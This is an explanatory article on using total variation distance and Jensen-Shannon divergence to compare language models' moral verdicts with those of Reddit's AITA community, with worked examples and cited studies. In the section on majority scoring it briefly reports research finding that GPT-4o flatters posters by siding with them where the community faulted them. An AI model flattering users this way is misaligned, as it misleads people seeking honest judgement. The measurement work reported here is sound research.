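# Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation distance as measures of the gap between model and human moral judgements

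## What is compared, and why a distribution is used

Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence each express the gap between two probability distributions as a single number. In research on the moral judgements of language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), one distribution comes from people and the other from a model. Each person reads an account of a conflict and says who was in the wrong. The model answers the same question about the same account many times. On either measure, 0 means that the people and the model gave each opinion in the same proportions, and 1 means that they had no opinion in common.

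Much of this research draws on r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were at fault, and strangers reply. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forum has 2.8 million weekly visitors. One post it discusses is titled "AITA for calling my fat friend fat after she called me a twig?"

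Commenters answer with one of five fixed labels, called verdicts. The last column of the table gives each verdict's share of individual judgements in a sample of 2,500 AITA posts. The sample comes from a large collection that *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) published.

| Verdict | Stands for | Meaning | Share in *Scruples* |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | not the asshole | the poster is not at fault (the other party is) | 54.4% |
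| YTA | you're the asshole | the poster is at fault | 29.8% |
| ESH | everyone sucks here | everyone involved is at fault | 4.8% |
| NAH | no asshole here | no one is at fault | 8.9% |
| INFO | more information needed | the commenter cannot judge yet | 2.1% |

The source community's judgements serve as the reference. Its members split almost evenly on the post about the friend. Chen and colleagues merged YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH, and found 54% of the verdicts against the poster and 46% in favour. On other posts, everyone agrees. In one post in *Scruples*, the poster had shut the door on a salesperson after a curt "not interested", and all seven commenters counted sided with the poster.

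### Scoring against the majority

The simplest way to grade a model on such posts is to treat the community's most common verdict as correct and count how often the model agrees. Many papers do this. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports the share of items where a model's label matches the human annotators' majority label. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how readily chatbots flatter their users, scores models against the AITA verdict and finds that GPT-4o answered NTA on 52% of the posts whose verdict was YTA.

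This is sensible for some purposes. It requires only one answer per dilemma, and AITA attaches a single official verdict to each post. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a model sides with the poster on 2,000 posts with the verdict YTA, which is a reasonable way to look for flattery. On a post like the salesperson's, the majority verdict loses almost no information.

Scoring a model against the majority verdict, though, loses much of the information about how closely it follows a community. Suppose that 51 of 100 commenters on one post say NTA and 49 say YTA, while on a second post 99 say NTA and one says YTA. Both posts enter the answer key as NTA. A model that answers YTA gets no credit on either, although it agrees with 49 people on the first post and only one on the second. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes the same loss when listeners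 name the emotion in a recorded voice. The majority label omits the minority answers and the strength of the winning answer, and a tie needs an outside rule to break it. Ties and one-vote wins are a practical worry on AITA too, because the median post in *Scruples* has eight judgements, so a single commenter can create or remove a majority.

Majority scoring also gives its best marks to a model that does not resemble the community. On the 51–49 post, a model that always answers NTA matches the key every time, while a model that copies the community exactly, answering NTA 51% of the time, matches the key only 51% of the time. Grading each model only on its most frequent answer avoids this problem, but it gives both models the same mark.

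An experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that the size of the split matters to people who want moral advice. In it, 2,159 participants judged AITA dilemmas, and some of them were shown what fraction of the forum agreed and disagreed with them, without any arguments, before they judged again. Of the judgements made after seeing those figures, 15.9% changed or lost confidence, against 5.3% in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. So people do treat the degree of disagreement as evidence, and a model that always returns the majority verdict gives them none of it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) adds that people presumably rely on advice most in contested cases, which is plausible but was not tested in the paper.

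There is a fairness complaint as well. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers label data, argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives on subjective questions such as whether a text is toxic, and that it does so along demographic lines. The review favours keeping the whole spread of labels. Lourie and colleagues had recommended much the same in 2020 for any task on which people naturally disagree: compare distributions, with a measure such as total variation distance, and drop the scores built for single right answers. (Whether a model *ought* to match a community is a separate question.)

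The majority verdict and its consensus, meaning the share of the community's judgements that fall on that verdict, describe the full distribution only when there are two possible verdicts. Consensus is 0.51 on the first invented post above and 0.99 on the second. Russo and colleagues keep only NTA and YTA, so in their data it runs from 0.5 to 1. With five verdicts, very different communities can share the same majority verdict and consensus. If 55% of commenters say NTA, the other 45% may all blame the poster, or may all think that no one did anything wrong.

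### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for one dilemma. The human distribution, $p$, is the share of the source community's judgements that went to each verdict, and the model distribution, $q$, is the same share for the model's repeated answers. The human figures are fairly close to the overall shares in *Scruples*. The model's answers are mostly NTA, with some YTA and no other verdicts.

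| Verdict | Human $p$ | Model $q$ | $p \log_2(1/p)$ | $q \log_2(1/q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.474 | 0.137 |
| YTA | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.332 |
| ESH | 0.10 | 0 | 0.332 | 0 |
| NAH | 0.08 | 0 | 0.292 | 0 |
| INFO | 0.02 | 0 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1.711 | 0.469 |

Majority scoring sees nothing wrong here. The community's most common verdict is NTA and so is the model's.

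Both $p$ and $q$ are categorical distributions, which assign the labels in a finite set nonnegative probabilities that sum to one. The labels have no order and no defined distances between them. For example, ESH does not lie between YTA and NAH, and reordering the rows would change none of the quantities below.

### Entropy

The two right-hand columns add up to the entropy of each distribution, which measures how spread out it is. The idea starts from a single verdict. If a verdict has probability $p_k$, then seeing it carries $\log_2(1/p_k)$ bits of surprise: one bit for a verdict with probability one half, two bits for one quarter, nothing for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise,

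$$H(p) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{1}{p_k},$$

where a verdict with probability zero adds nothing. With five verdicts it runs from 0, when every judgement is the same, to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.322$ bits, when all five are equally common.

The human distribution has an entropy of 1.711 bits and the model distribution 0.469 bits. As a measure of how divided each one is, raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an equivalent number of equally likely verdicts, about 3.3 for the community and 1.4 for the model.

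Real models can vary less in their answers than this invented one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) put 200 AITA dilemmas to four models from 2024 and 2025, fifteen times each, and computed the entropy of the answers. They report it as a fraction of the maximum. Converted to bits, the averages range from about 0.10 for GPT-4.1 to 0.36 for DeepSeek V3. They sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.4, which partly explains the low entropy. A higher temperature gives chance a larger role in a model's answers and would have spread them out more.

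Comparing two entropies shows whether a model's answers are about as spread out as people's. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) makes this comparison by checking whether the texts with the most spread-out human labels also have the most spread-out model labels. But entropy cannot measure the gap between the model's judgements and people's. A model that answered YTA 90% of the time and NTA 10% would also have an entropy of 0.469 bits, even though it would usually side against the poster on a dilemma where most of the community sides with them.

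### Kullback-Leibler divergence

For the gap, the classic quantity in information theory is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Imagine someone who expects verdicts to arrive in the proportions $q$ when they really arrive in the proportions $p$. That person will be more surprised, on average, than someone who knew $p$ all along, and the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$ is the average excess:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

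It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is also asymmetric, so exchanging $p$ and $q$ generally gives a different number.

Start with the divergence of the model distribution from the human one. Only the verdicts that the model gives contribute:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = 0.90 \log_2 \frac{0.90}{0.55} + 0.10 \log_2 \frac{0.10}{0.25} = 0.639 - 0.132 = 0.507 \text{ bits}.$$

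The result, 0.507, is finite, but it does not depend on how the fifth of the community that chose ESH, NAH or INFO was divided among those three verdicts.

In the other direction, the divergence of the human distribution from the model distribution is infinite, because the sum contains the term $0.10 \log_2 (0.10/0)$ for ESH. Someone who relied on the model would have ruled out ESH completely, but one commenter in ten gives that judgement. INFO, with 2% of the judgements, would have made the divergence infinite on its own.

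An infinite value is a problem because it hides all other differences between models. A model that reproduced the community's verdicts perfectly except for never answering INFO would get infinity, and so would a model that answered YTA every time. One such dilemma also makes the average over a thousand dilemmas infinite. Zeros can easily occur by chance. If a model has a 2% chance of answering ESH, fifteen answers will contain no ESH about 74% of the time, so an observed zero need not mean that the model would never give that verdict. *Scruples* shows the same problem with cross-entropy, which equals the entropy of $p$ plus the KL divergence of $p$ from $q$. Lourie and colleagues tried a baseline that puts all its probability on one verdict, and their results list its cross-entropy as "NaN" ("not a number").

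The usual fix is to replace each zero with a small probability and scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1. The divergence then depends on the small probability chosen. In the example, the divergence of $p$ from $q$ is 1.20 bits if each of the three missing verdicts is given 0.001 and 3.19 bits if each is given one in a million, even though the community's and the model's judgements are the same in both cases. Total variation distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence can be calculated without such a constant. Both stay finite however many zeros there are, and both give the same value whichever distribution comes first.

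### The steps of the measurement

Whichever of the two distances a study uses, the procedure is roughly this:

1. **Collect the human verdicts.** For each dilemma, count the community's judgements and turn the counts into shares. This gives $p$. Russo and colleagues had direct replies from 42 users per dilemma on average.
2. **Sample the model.** Put the same dilemma to the model repeatedly and record the share of answers on each verdict. This gives $q$. Russo and colleagues asked once for every human judgement they had, so that both distributions rested on the same number of answers.
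3. **Compute the distance for each dilemma.**
4. **Average over the dilemmas.** The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. Suppose that a community says NTA unanimously on one post and YTA unanimously on another, and that a model does the reverse. Pool the answers first and both sides show an even split, for a distance of 0. Take each post separately and the distance is 1 both times.
5. **Compare the average with a baseline.** An average distance of 0.25, say, is hard to read alone. One useful comparison is a predictor that ignores the text and returns the forum's overall shares for every dilemma, since a model that does no better has shown no sign of telling one dilemma from another. Majority scoring needs the same precaution: by the count in *amitheasshole flairs*, 72% of official verdicts between November 2022 and April 2023 were NTA, so a program that printed "NTA" without reading anything would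 have agreed with the forum nearly three times in four.

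## Total variation distance

Total variation distance (TVD) is the simpler of the two measures. For each verdict, take the difference between the human share and the model share and ignore its sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

For the running example, the differences are as follows.

| Verdict | Human $p$ | Model $q$ | Absolute difference | Smaller of the two shares |
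|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| YTA | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| ESH | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| NAH | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| INFO | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.70, so the TVD is 0.35. INFO, which alone made the KL divergence infinite, adds only 0.01 to the distance.

Halving the sum of absolute differences corrects for double counting. Each distribution sums to one, so if the model gives some verdicts more probability than the community does, it must give others less by the same total amount. In the example, it gives NTA 0.35 too much and the other four verdicts together 0.35 too little.

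### What a distance of 0.35 means

TVD has several equivalent definitions, and each gives the number a concrete meaning.

One of them concerns sets of verdicts. For example, the community gives one of the two verdicts that fault the poster, YTA or ESH, 35% of the time and the model does so 10% of the time, a gap of 0.25. Five verdicts form 32 sets, and TVD is the largest gap on any of them. This gap occurs for the set of verdicts that the model gives more often than the community does, which here contains only NTA. Adding any other verdict would narrow the gap, because the community gives all the others more often. A TVD of 0.35 therefore means that for any yes-or-no question about a verdict, such as "Does it fault the poster?" or "Does it fault anyone?", the model's rate of "yes" is within 35 percentage points of the community's.

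TVD is also one minus the overlap of the two distributions. The overlap is the sum of the smaller share on each verdict,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = 1 - \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k),$$

which in the example is $1 - 0.65 = 0.35$. If the two distributions are drawn as bar charts, one on top of the other, the overlap is the area that both charts cover. Nielsen and Sun (2018), in *Guaranteed Deterministic Bounds on the Total Variation Distance between Univariate Mixtures*, call it the "histogram similarity".

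The overlap leads to probably the most useful interpretation of TVD for moral judgements, which is the smallest share of judgements that must change for the distributions to match. Pairing 100 community judgements with 100 model answers so that as many pairs as possible are identical gives 55 pairs of NTA and 10 of YTA. That leaves 35 NTA answers from the model and 15 YTA, 10 ESH, 8 NAH and 2 INFO judgements from the community. Changing those 35 answers would make the distributions match, and changing fewer would not. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives the general rule that the best pairing matches the smaller of the two shares for each verdict and leaves only the excess unpaired.

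TVD gives every change of answer the same weight. Moving an answer from NTA to NAH withdraws the blame from the other party, while moving it from NTA to YTA puts the blame on the poster. Most people would call the second a bigger reversal.

This share differs from the chance that a random commenter and a random answer from the model disagree, which is 48% in the example rather than 35%. If the model copied the community perfectly, the chance of disagreement would rise to 62%, because two random members of a divided community often disagree. A raw disagreement rate therefore favours a model that is more certain than the community, whereas TVD is lowest, at 0, for a perfect copy.

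The last meaning comes from a guessing game, which the lecture notes *Learning and testing probability distributions* describe. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. On heads they draw a verdict at random from the community, and on tails from the model. They then show the verdict to a guesser, who knows both distributions and has to name the source. The best strategy is to name whichever source gives that verdict more often, so the guesser says "model" on seeing NTA and "community" on seeing anything else. This is right 90% of the time when the verdict came from the model and 45% of the time when it came from the community, or 67.5% overall. In general the best possible chance of winning is

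$$\frac{1 + \mathrm{TVD}(p,q)}{2}.$$

Blind guessing wins half the time. A TVD of 0.35 raises that to 0.675, and a TVD of 1 makes the guesser infallible.

The game allows only one verdict, and a guesser who saw more would do better. With two independent verdicts on the same dilemma from the same source, the best guesser in the example is right about 75% of the time, and with five, about 88%. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, explains how to handle this case by treating the whole batch of verdicts as a single draw from a larger distribution and computing the TVD between the two larger distributions. A low TVD means that one verdict reveals little about its source, but with enough verdicts any difference between a model and a community, however small, becomes detectable.

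### Properties

TVD is a metric. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, it is the same in both directions, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances from a third. The triangle inequality is useful when a study compares several models with one community. If one model is 0.10 from the community and another is 0.35 from it, the two models must be between 0.25 and 0.45 apart, even if the study never compares them directly.

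TVD also never exceeds 1. *Learning and testing probability distributions* recommends it partly for this reason, since a reader can make sense of a value such as 0.1 without looking up the scale.

Because the scale is the same for every dilemma, averages are easy to interpret too. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) define how well a model matches a group's opinions by the average TVD. They asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women answer survey questions. The best result, 0.226, came from Anthropic's Opus model when it stated the percentages directly. This means that, on average, about 23% of the answers in its predicted distributions would have had to change to match the group's. A baseline that spread its answers evenly over the options scored 0.363.

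Another of their baselines put all its probability on the group's most popular answer, and it did worse than the even spread. That may look odd, because majority scoring would have given it full marks. The running example shows how it happens. A model that always answers NTA is 0.45 from the community, which is one minus the consensus. A model that gives each of the five verdicts a fifth of the time is 0.40 away. The second model knows nothing about the dilemma, but it at least gives some of its answers to the views of the minority. (When consensus is high the order reverses, so this is no general argument for answering at random.)

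### The two-verdict case

With only two verdicts, TVD is the absolute difference between the two distributions' probabilities for either verdict. Suppose that 70% of a community finds an action acceptable and 30% finds it unacceptable, while a model's answers split 90 to 10. The difference is 0.20 on "acceptable" and, necessarily, 0.20 on "unacceptable", so the TVD, which is half the sum, is 0.20. Levin's *Coupling* does the same calculation for two biased coins and gets the absolute difference between their chances of heads.

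A paper can report TVD without using the name. Russo and colleagues measure alignment on each dilemma as the absolute difference between the share of people who judge the action acceptable and the share of the model's answers with that verdict. With two possible verdicts, this difference is the TVD, so every interpretation given for 0.35 also applies to their figures.

This shortcut fails with more than two verdicts, because the gap on a single verdict can then be smaller than the TVD, though never larger. In the running example, the gap on YTA is only 0.15, so a study that tracked only the rate of YTA would miss more than half of the TVD.

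The absolute value also removes the direction of the error. A model that accepts an action 20 percentage points more often than humans do and a model that accepts it 20 points less often both get a TVD of 0.20. Checking whether a model is too lenient requires the signed difference as well.

### The factor of one half

Some authors leave out the ½ and still call the result total variation distance. Their version ranges from 0 to 2 and gives 0.70 for the running example. Tulsiani calls the sum of absolute differences the $\ell_1$ distance and defines TVD as half of it. With two verdicts, the $\ell_1$ distance is twice the difference in either verdict's proportion.

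It is hard to tell from the results alone whether a paper has left out the ½. A value above 1 shows that the ½ is missing, but a value of 0.4 could be either a TVD of 0.4 or an $\ell_1$ distance that corresponds to a TVD of 0.2. Before comparing figures from two papers, it helps to check the formula in each, or the stated maximum if there is no formula.

### Merging verdicts

TVD depends on the list of verdicts as well as on the judgements. Researchers often shorten that list, either by merging verdicts or by dropping some.

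Chen and colleagues merge NTA with NAH and YTA with ESH. In the running example, with INFO as a third label, this merger gives a distribution of 0.63, 0.35 and 0.02 for the community and 0.90, 0.10 and 0 for the model. The absolute differences are 0.27, 0.25 and 0.02, so the TVD falls from 0.35 to 0.27.

The whole drop of 0.08 comes from merging NTA and NAH. The model gives NTA too often and NAH too rarely, and these errors partly cancel when the two labels are merged. Merging YTA and ESH doesn't change the TVD, because the model gives both too rarely. For the same reason, merging everything except NTA into one label would leave the TVD unchanged at 0.35.

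Nielsen and Sun prove that merging labels can never raise TVD. In the guessing game, a guesser who sees the original verdict can always ignore the extra detail, so seeing only the merged label can't improve their chances. They also note, however, that merging can raise the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. For example, if a community splits evenly between NTA and NAH while a model splits evenly between YTA and ESH, merging NTA with NAH and YTA with ESH raises the Euclidean distance from 1 to about 1.41, while the TVD stays at 1.

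*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) shows how large the effect can be. It compares the labels that people and models gave to the same material, using both a fine-grained and a coarser set of labels.

| Comparison | TVD, fine-grained labels | TVD, high-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with other humans | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Several models combined, with humans | 0.49 | 0.32 |
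| GPT-5 with humans | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with humans | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Randomized baseline with humans | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Every distance is smaller with the high-level labels than with the fine-grained ones, though some shrink more than others. GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B are tied on the fine-grained labels, but GPT-5 is clearly closer to the human annotators on the high-level ones. The combined models are only 0.04 worse than the human comparison on the fine-grained labels and 0.13 worse on the high-level ones. Much of the disagreement among people was apparently over fine distinctions, and it disappears when the labels become coarser, while the models' disagreement with people was more often about the broad category.

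### Dropping verdicts

A researcher can instead drop verdicts, which means discarding every judgement with an unwanted label and rescaling the remaining proportions to sum to one. Studies that keep only NTA and YTA may do this. In the running example, 80% of the community's judgements remain, and the human distribution becomes $0.55/0.80 = 0.6875$ for NTA and $0.3125$ for YTA. The model never used the other verdicts, so its distribution stays at 0.90 and 0.10. The TVD is now 0.2125.

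The same invented judgements therefore give four different distances, depending on the labels:

| Labels | TVD |
|---|---|
| All five verdicts | 0.35 |
| NTA+NAH, YTA+ESH, INFO | 0.27 |
| NTA+NAH, YTA+ESH (INFO dropped) | 0.257 |
| NTA, YTA (the others dropped) | 0.2125 |

All the shorter lists bring the model closer to the community here, but only merging is guaranteed not to increase the distance. For example, if the shares of NTA, YTA and INFO on a dilemma are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80 for the community and 0.19, 0.01 and 0.80 for the model, the TVD is 0.09. Dropping INFO and rescaling changes the NTA and YTA shares to 0.50 and 0.50 for the community and 0.95 and 0.05 for the model, which raises the TVD to 0.45. Only a fifth of the judgements remain on each side, so rescaling multiplies the difference by five.

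Dropping INFO can also shrink the distance. If the community splits evenly between NTA and YTA, and the model answers INFO 99% of the time and splits the other 1% evenly between NTA and YTA, the TVD is 0.99. Dropping INFO and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 reduces it to 0, even though the model almost never gave a judgement.

The proof for merging doesn't cover these cases because merging keeps every judgement and relabels it by a fixed rule. Dropping verdicts removes judgements, often a different share from the community than from the model. In the example with 80% INFO, the TVD of 0.09 compares all the answers from the community and the model, while 0.45 compares only the minority that took a side. Either may be worth knowing, but a TVD computed after dropping verdicts is hard to interpret unless the study also reports what fraction of the human judgements, and of the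 model's answers, it dropped.

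## Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence becomes infinite if a model never gives a verdict that at least one commenter gave. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two rather than with the other one. *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) introduced it as one of a class of measures that stay finite even when an outcome has zero probability under only one of the distributions.

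The calculation starts with the midpoint, $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$, which is the share of each verdict in an equal mixture of community judgements and model answers. JSD is the average of the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from this midpoint:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

For the running example:

| Verdict | Human $p$ | Model $q$ | Midpoint $m$ | $p \log_2(p/m)$ | $q \log_2(q/m)$ | Half the sum of the two terms |
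|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.725 | −0.219 | 0.281 | 0.031 |
| YTA | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.129 | −0.081 | 0.024 |
| ESH | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.050 |
| NAH | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.040 |
| INFO | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.155 |

The JSD is 0.155 bits. Swapping $p$ and $q$ does not change it, because the midpoint stays the same and the two divergences being averaged trade places.

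There is a second way to write JSD, using only entropies. Since $\log_2(p_k/m_k)$ equals $\log_2(1/m_k) - \log_2(1/p_k)$, the KL divergence of $p$ from $m$ is $\sum_k p_k \log_2(1/m_k) - H(p)$, and the same goes for $q$. In the average of the two, the weight on each $\log_2(1/m_k)$ is $\tfrac12(p_k+q_k)$, which is $m_k$ itself. So

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q).$$

The midpoint has an entropy of 1.245 bits. The community's 1.711 and the model's 0.469 average 1.090, and the difference is again 0.155.

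In this form, JSD is the extra spread that comes from mixing the two distributions. By Jensen's inequality, it is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The measure is named after this inequality and Claude Shannon, who defined entropy.

Although the formula contains only entropies, JSD detects differences that comparing $H(p)$ with $H(q)$ would miss. For example, swapping the model's shares of NTA and YTA leaves its entropy unchanged but makes the midpoint more spread out, which raises the JSD to 0.364 bits.

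### Why it stays finite and never exceeds one bit

The midpoint $m$ gives every verdict at least half the probability that either distribution gives it. A verdict that occurs in $p$ or $q$ therefore has a nonzero probability in $m$, which avoids division by zero. In the running example, the model never answers ESH, so $m$ is half of $p$ for that verdict, the ratio $p/m$ is 2, and its logarithm is one bit. ESH adds half of its 10% share, or 0.05 bits, to the divergence. Any verdict that only one side gives also adds half its share.

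JSD is at most one bit, because it is an average of the logarithms of the ratios $p_k/m_k$ and $q_k/m_k$, and none of these ratios can be greater than 2. It reaches 1 only if every nonzero ratio is 2, meaning the community and the model have no verdict in common.

JSD is also much less sensitive than KL divergence to how a researcher handles zeros. Replacing the model's zeros with 0.001 gives a JSD of 0.145 bits, and replacing them with 0.000001 gives 0.155 bits. The same change in replacement value more than doubled the KL divergence.

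### What one verdict reveals about its source

In the guessing game from the section on total variation distance, JSD is the average amount by which seeing the verdict reduces the guesser's uncertainty about whether it came from the community or the model. That uncertainty starts at one bit because the two sources are equally likely.

| Verdict | How often it appears | Chance that it came from the community | Uncertainty left (bits) |
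|---|---|---|---|
| NTA | 0.725 | 0.379 | 0.958 |
| YTA | 0.175 | 0.714 | 0.863 |
| ESH | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| NAH | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| INFO | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

An NTA verdict leaves the guesser almost as unsure of the source as before, while an ESH verdict identifies it. The average of the last column, weighted by how often each verdict appears, is 0.845 bits of remaining uncertainty, so one verdict removes 0.155 bits on average. This reduction is the mutual information between the verdict and its source.

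DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, explain the JSD using transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They sorted the words into 116 categories of meaning and built one distribution from trials that ended in a conviction and another from trials that ended in an acquittal. If an observer walks into a trial at random and hears a single word, the JSD between the two distributions is the average amount the observer learns from that word about how the trial will end.

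In a study of moral judgements, the source (community or model) replaces the trial's outcome, and a verdict replaces the word. DeDeo and colleagues note that their question does not depend on causes, since the words might have influenced the outcome or might only reflect something else that did. Likewise, JSD measures how well verdicts distinguish a model from a community but does not show why the two differ.

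The courtroom example also shows why JSD has a more general, weighted form. Roughly three-quarters of defendants at the Old Bailey in the year before Long's trial were found guilty, so the observer starts with odds of about three to one on guilt. The weighted form replaces the two halves in the formula, including those in the midpoint, with the starting probabilities of the two sources. With weights of 0.75 for the community and 0.25 for the model, the running example gives 0.103 bits instead of 0.155. The maximum also falls, to 0.811 bits, because an observer who starts at three to one has less to learn. Equal weights are usual, and they make sense for comparing a model with a community because the number of answers each supplied should not affect how much it counts.

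### How many verdicts it takes to tell the sources apart

In *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) extend the game to many verdicts and ask how many are enough to identify the source at a chosen error rate. They assume that the verdicts are independent draws from one source, that both sources are equally likely at the start, and that both distributions allow the same set of verdicts. The guesser, which they call a classifier, knows both distributions exactly. These conditions are demanding; for example, verdicts may not be independent if commenters read each other's replies before judging.

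The best classifier under these conditions uses the likelihood ratio. It works out how probable the whole batch of verdicts would be under each distribution and names the source that makes the batch more probable. Richter and colleagues prove that with $N$ verdicts its chance of error is at most $2^{-N \cdot \mathrm{JSD}}$, with JSD in bits. To bring the error down to $\epsilon$, it is therefore enough to have

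$$N \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\epsilon)}{\mathrm{JSD}}.$$

Halving the JSD doubles this number. Earlier work had related the number of samples to a similar measure, the Hellinger distance, up to constant factors. The new proof gives explicit constants for JSD.

For an error of 5% in the running example, the formula gives 28 verdicts, but a direct calculation shows that ten are enough. (The example breaks the assumption about a shared set of verdicts, but the proof still holds when some shares are zero.) So the formula is useful for a rough sense of scale but doesn't give the smallest number that would work. For example, it shows that a JSD of 0.01 bits needs no more than 433 verdicts on a dilemma.

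Their second classifier makes a separate guess from each verdict and then takes a majority vote of an odd number of guesses. For this one, they give the sufficient number as

$$N \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\mathrm{JSD}^2},$$

so halving the JSD quadruples it. The vote is less efficient because it ignores how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose that the community and the model both answer NTA 90% of the time, but the community's other judgements are all ESH and the model's are all NAH. The JSD is 0.10 bits. The likelihood-ratio classifier only has to wait for the first ESH or NAH, and 22 verdicts bring its error below 5%. In the majority vote, every NTA leads to a blind guess, and these guesses swamp the few votes that carry real information. Each vote is right 55% of the time, and reaching the same accuracy takes roughly 270 of them.

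This second result holds only if a guess from one verdict is wrong equally often for both sources, a condition the theorem does not list. The running example does not meet this condition, because the best single guess is wrong for 10% of the model's verdicts and 55% of the community's. Most of the community's verdicts are NTA, which counts as a vote for the model, so a majority vote over many verdicts will almost always favor the model, whatever the source. The formula gives 251 verdicts for an error of 5%, but the actual error with 251 is about 47%. The proof treats wrong guesses as independent events with a single error rate, which is false when the rate depends on the source. The likelihood-ratio result does not have this problem.

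### Merging verdicts

Merging verdicts can never raise JSD, for the same reason that it can never raise TVD. According to DeDeo and colleagues, JSD falls by exactly the share of the midpoint that falls under the merged label, multiplied by the information that the original verdicts give about the source once the merged label is known. In the running example, merging ESH, NAH and INFO into "other" leaves JSD unchanged, because all three verdicts come only from the community, and therefore so does "other".

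The more common merger, which combines NTA with NAH and YTA with ESH, cuts the JSD from 0.155 to 0.080 bits. Before the merger, an NAH verdict could only have come from the community. Afterwards, it is indistinguishable from an NTA, which the model gives most of the time. Combining NTA with NAH accounts for 0.054 bits of the reduction, and combining YTA with ESH accounts for the other 0.021.

### The Jensen-Shannon distance

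Unlike TVD, JSD does not obey the triangle inequality. If one community unanimously answers NTA, another unanimously answers YTA, and a model splits evenly between the two, the JSD between the communities is 1 bit, but the JSD between the model and each community is only 0.311 bits. The model's divergences from the two communities sum to 0.623 bits, which is less than the 1 bit between the communities.

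Taking the square root, which gives the Jensen-Shannon distance, fixes this. In the same example, the communities are still 1 apart, but the model is now 0.558 from each, so the total distance from one community to the other through the model is 1.116.

Two papers established the general result. Endres and Schindelin (2003), in *A new metric for probability distributions*, introduced a metric closely related to JSD. Österreicher and Vajda (2003), in *A new class of metric divergences on probability spaces*, proved that suitable powers of a family of divergences are metrics. One member of this family is the sum of the two KL divergences from the midpoint, which is twice the usual JSD, and its square root is a metric. The doubling doesn't affect the triangle inequality because it scales every distance by the same factor.

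Okamura (2023), in *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, proved that raising JSD to any power above one half violates the triangle inequality for some distributions. The proof uses three two-verdict distributions close to an even split, with the second halfway between the first and the third. For small differences, JSD behaves like a squared distance, so the JSD between the second distribution and each of the others is only about a quarter of the JSD between the first and the third. These two quarters add up to about half of the direct JSD, but the triangle inequality requires them to add up to at least all of it. Taking the square root turns each quarter into a half, so the two square roots add up to about the square root of the direct JSD.

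The Jensen-Shannon distance is a better choice than the divergence for work that depends on the triangle inequality, such as mapping several models and communities by how far apart they are, or grouping them into clusters. For a single model and a single community, the two contain the same information, since the distance is the square root of the divergence.

Readers cannot convert a study's mean JSD into its mean Jensen-Shannon distance without the figures for each dilemma, because the average of several square roots is generally not the square root of the average. The choice of measure can even change which model scores better. Suppose one model has JSDs of 0 and 0.36 bits on two dilemmas and another has 0.16 bits on both. The second model has the lower mean JSD (0.16 against 0.18), but the first has the lower mean distance (0.30 against 0.40), because taking the square root reduces the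 weight of large errors relative to moderate ones.

### Units and software

Jensen-Shannon divergence is in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The same comparison can appear as several different numbers, depending on the base and on whether a paper reports the divergence or its square root.

| Quantity | Running example | Largest possible value | Unanimous community, evenly split model |
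|---|---|---|---|
| JSD in bits | 0.155 | 1 | 0.311 |
| JSD in nats | 0.107 | 0.693 | 0.216 |
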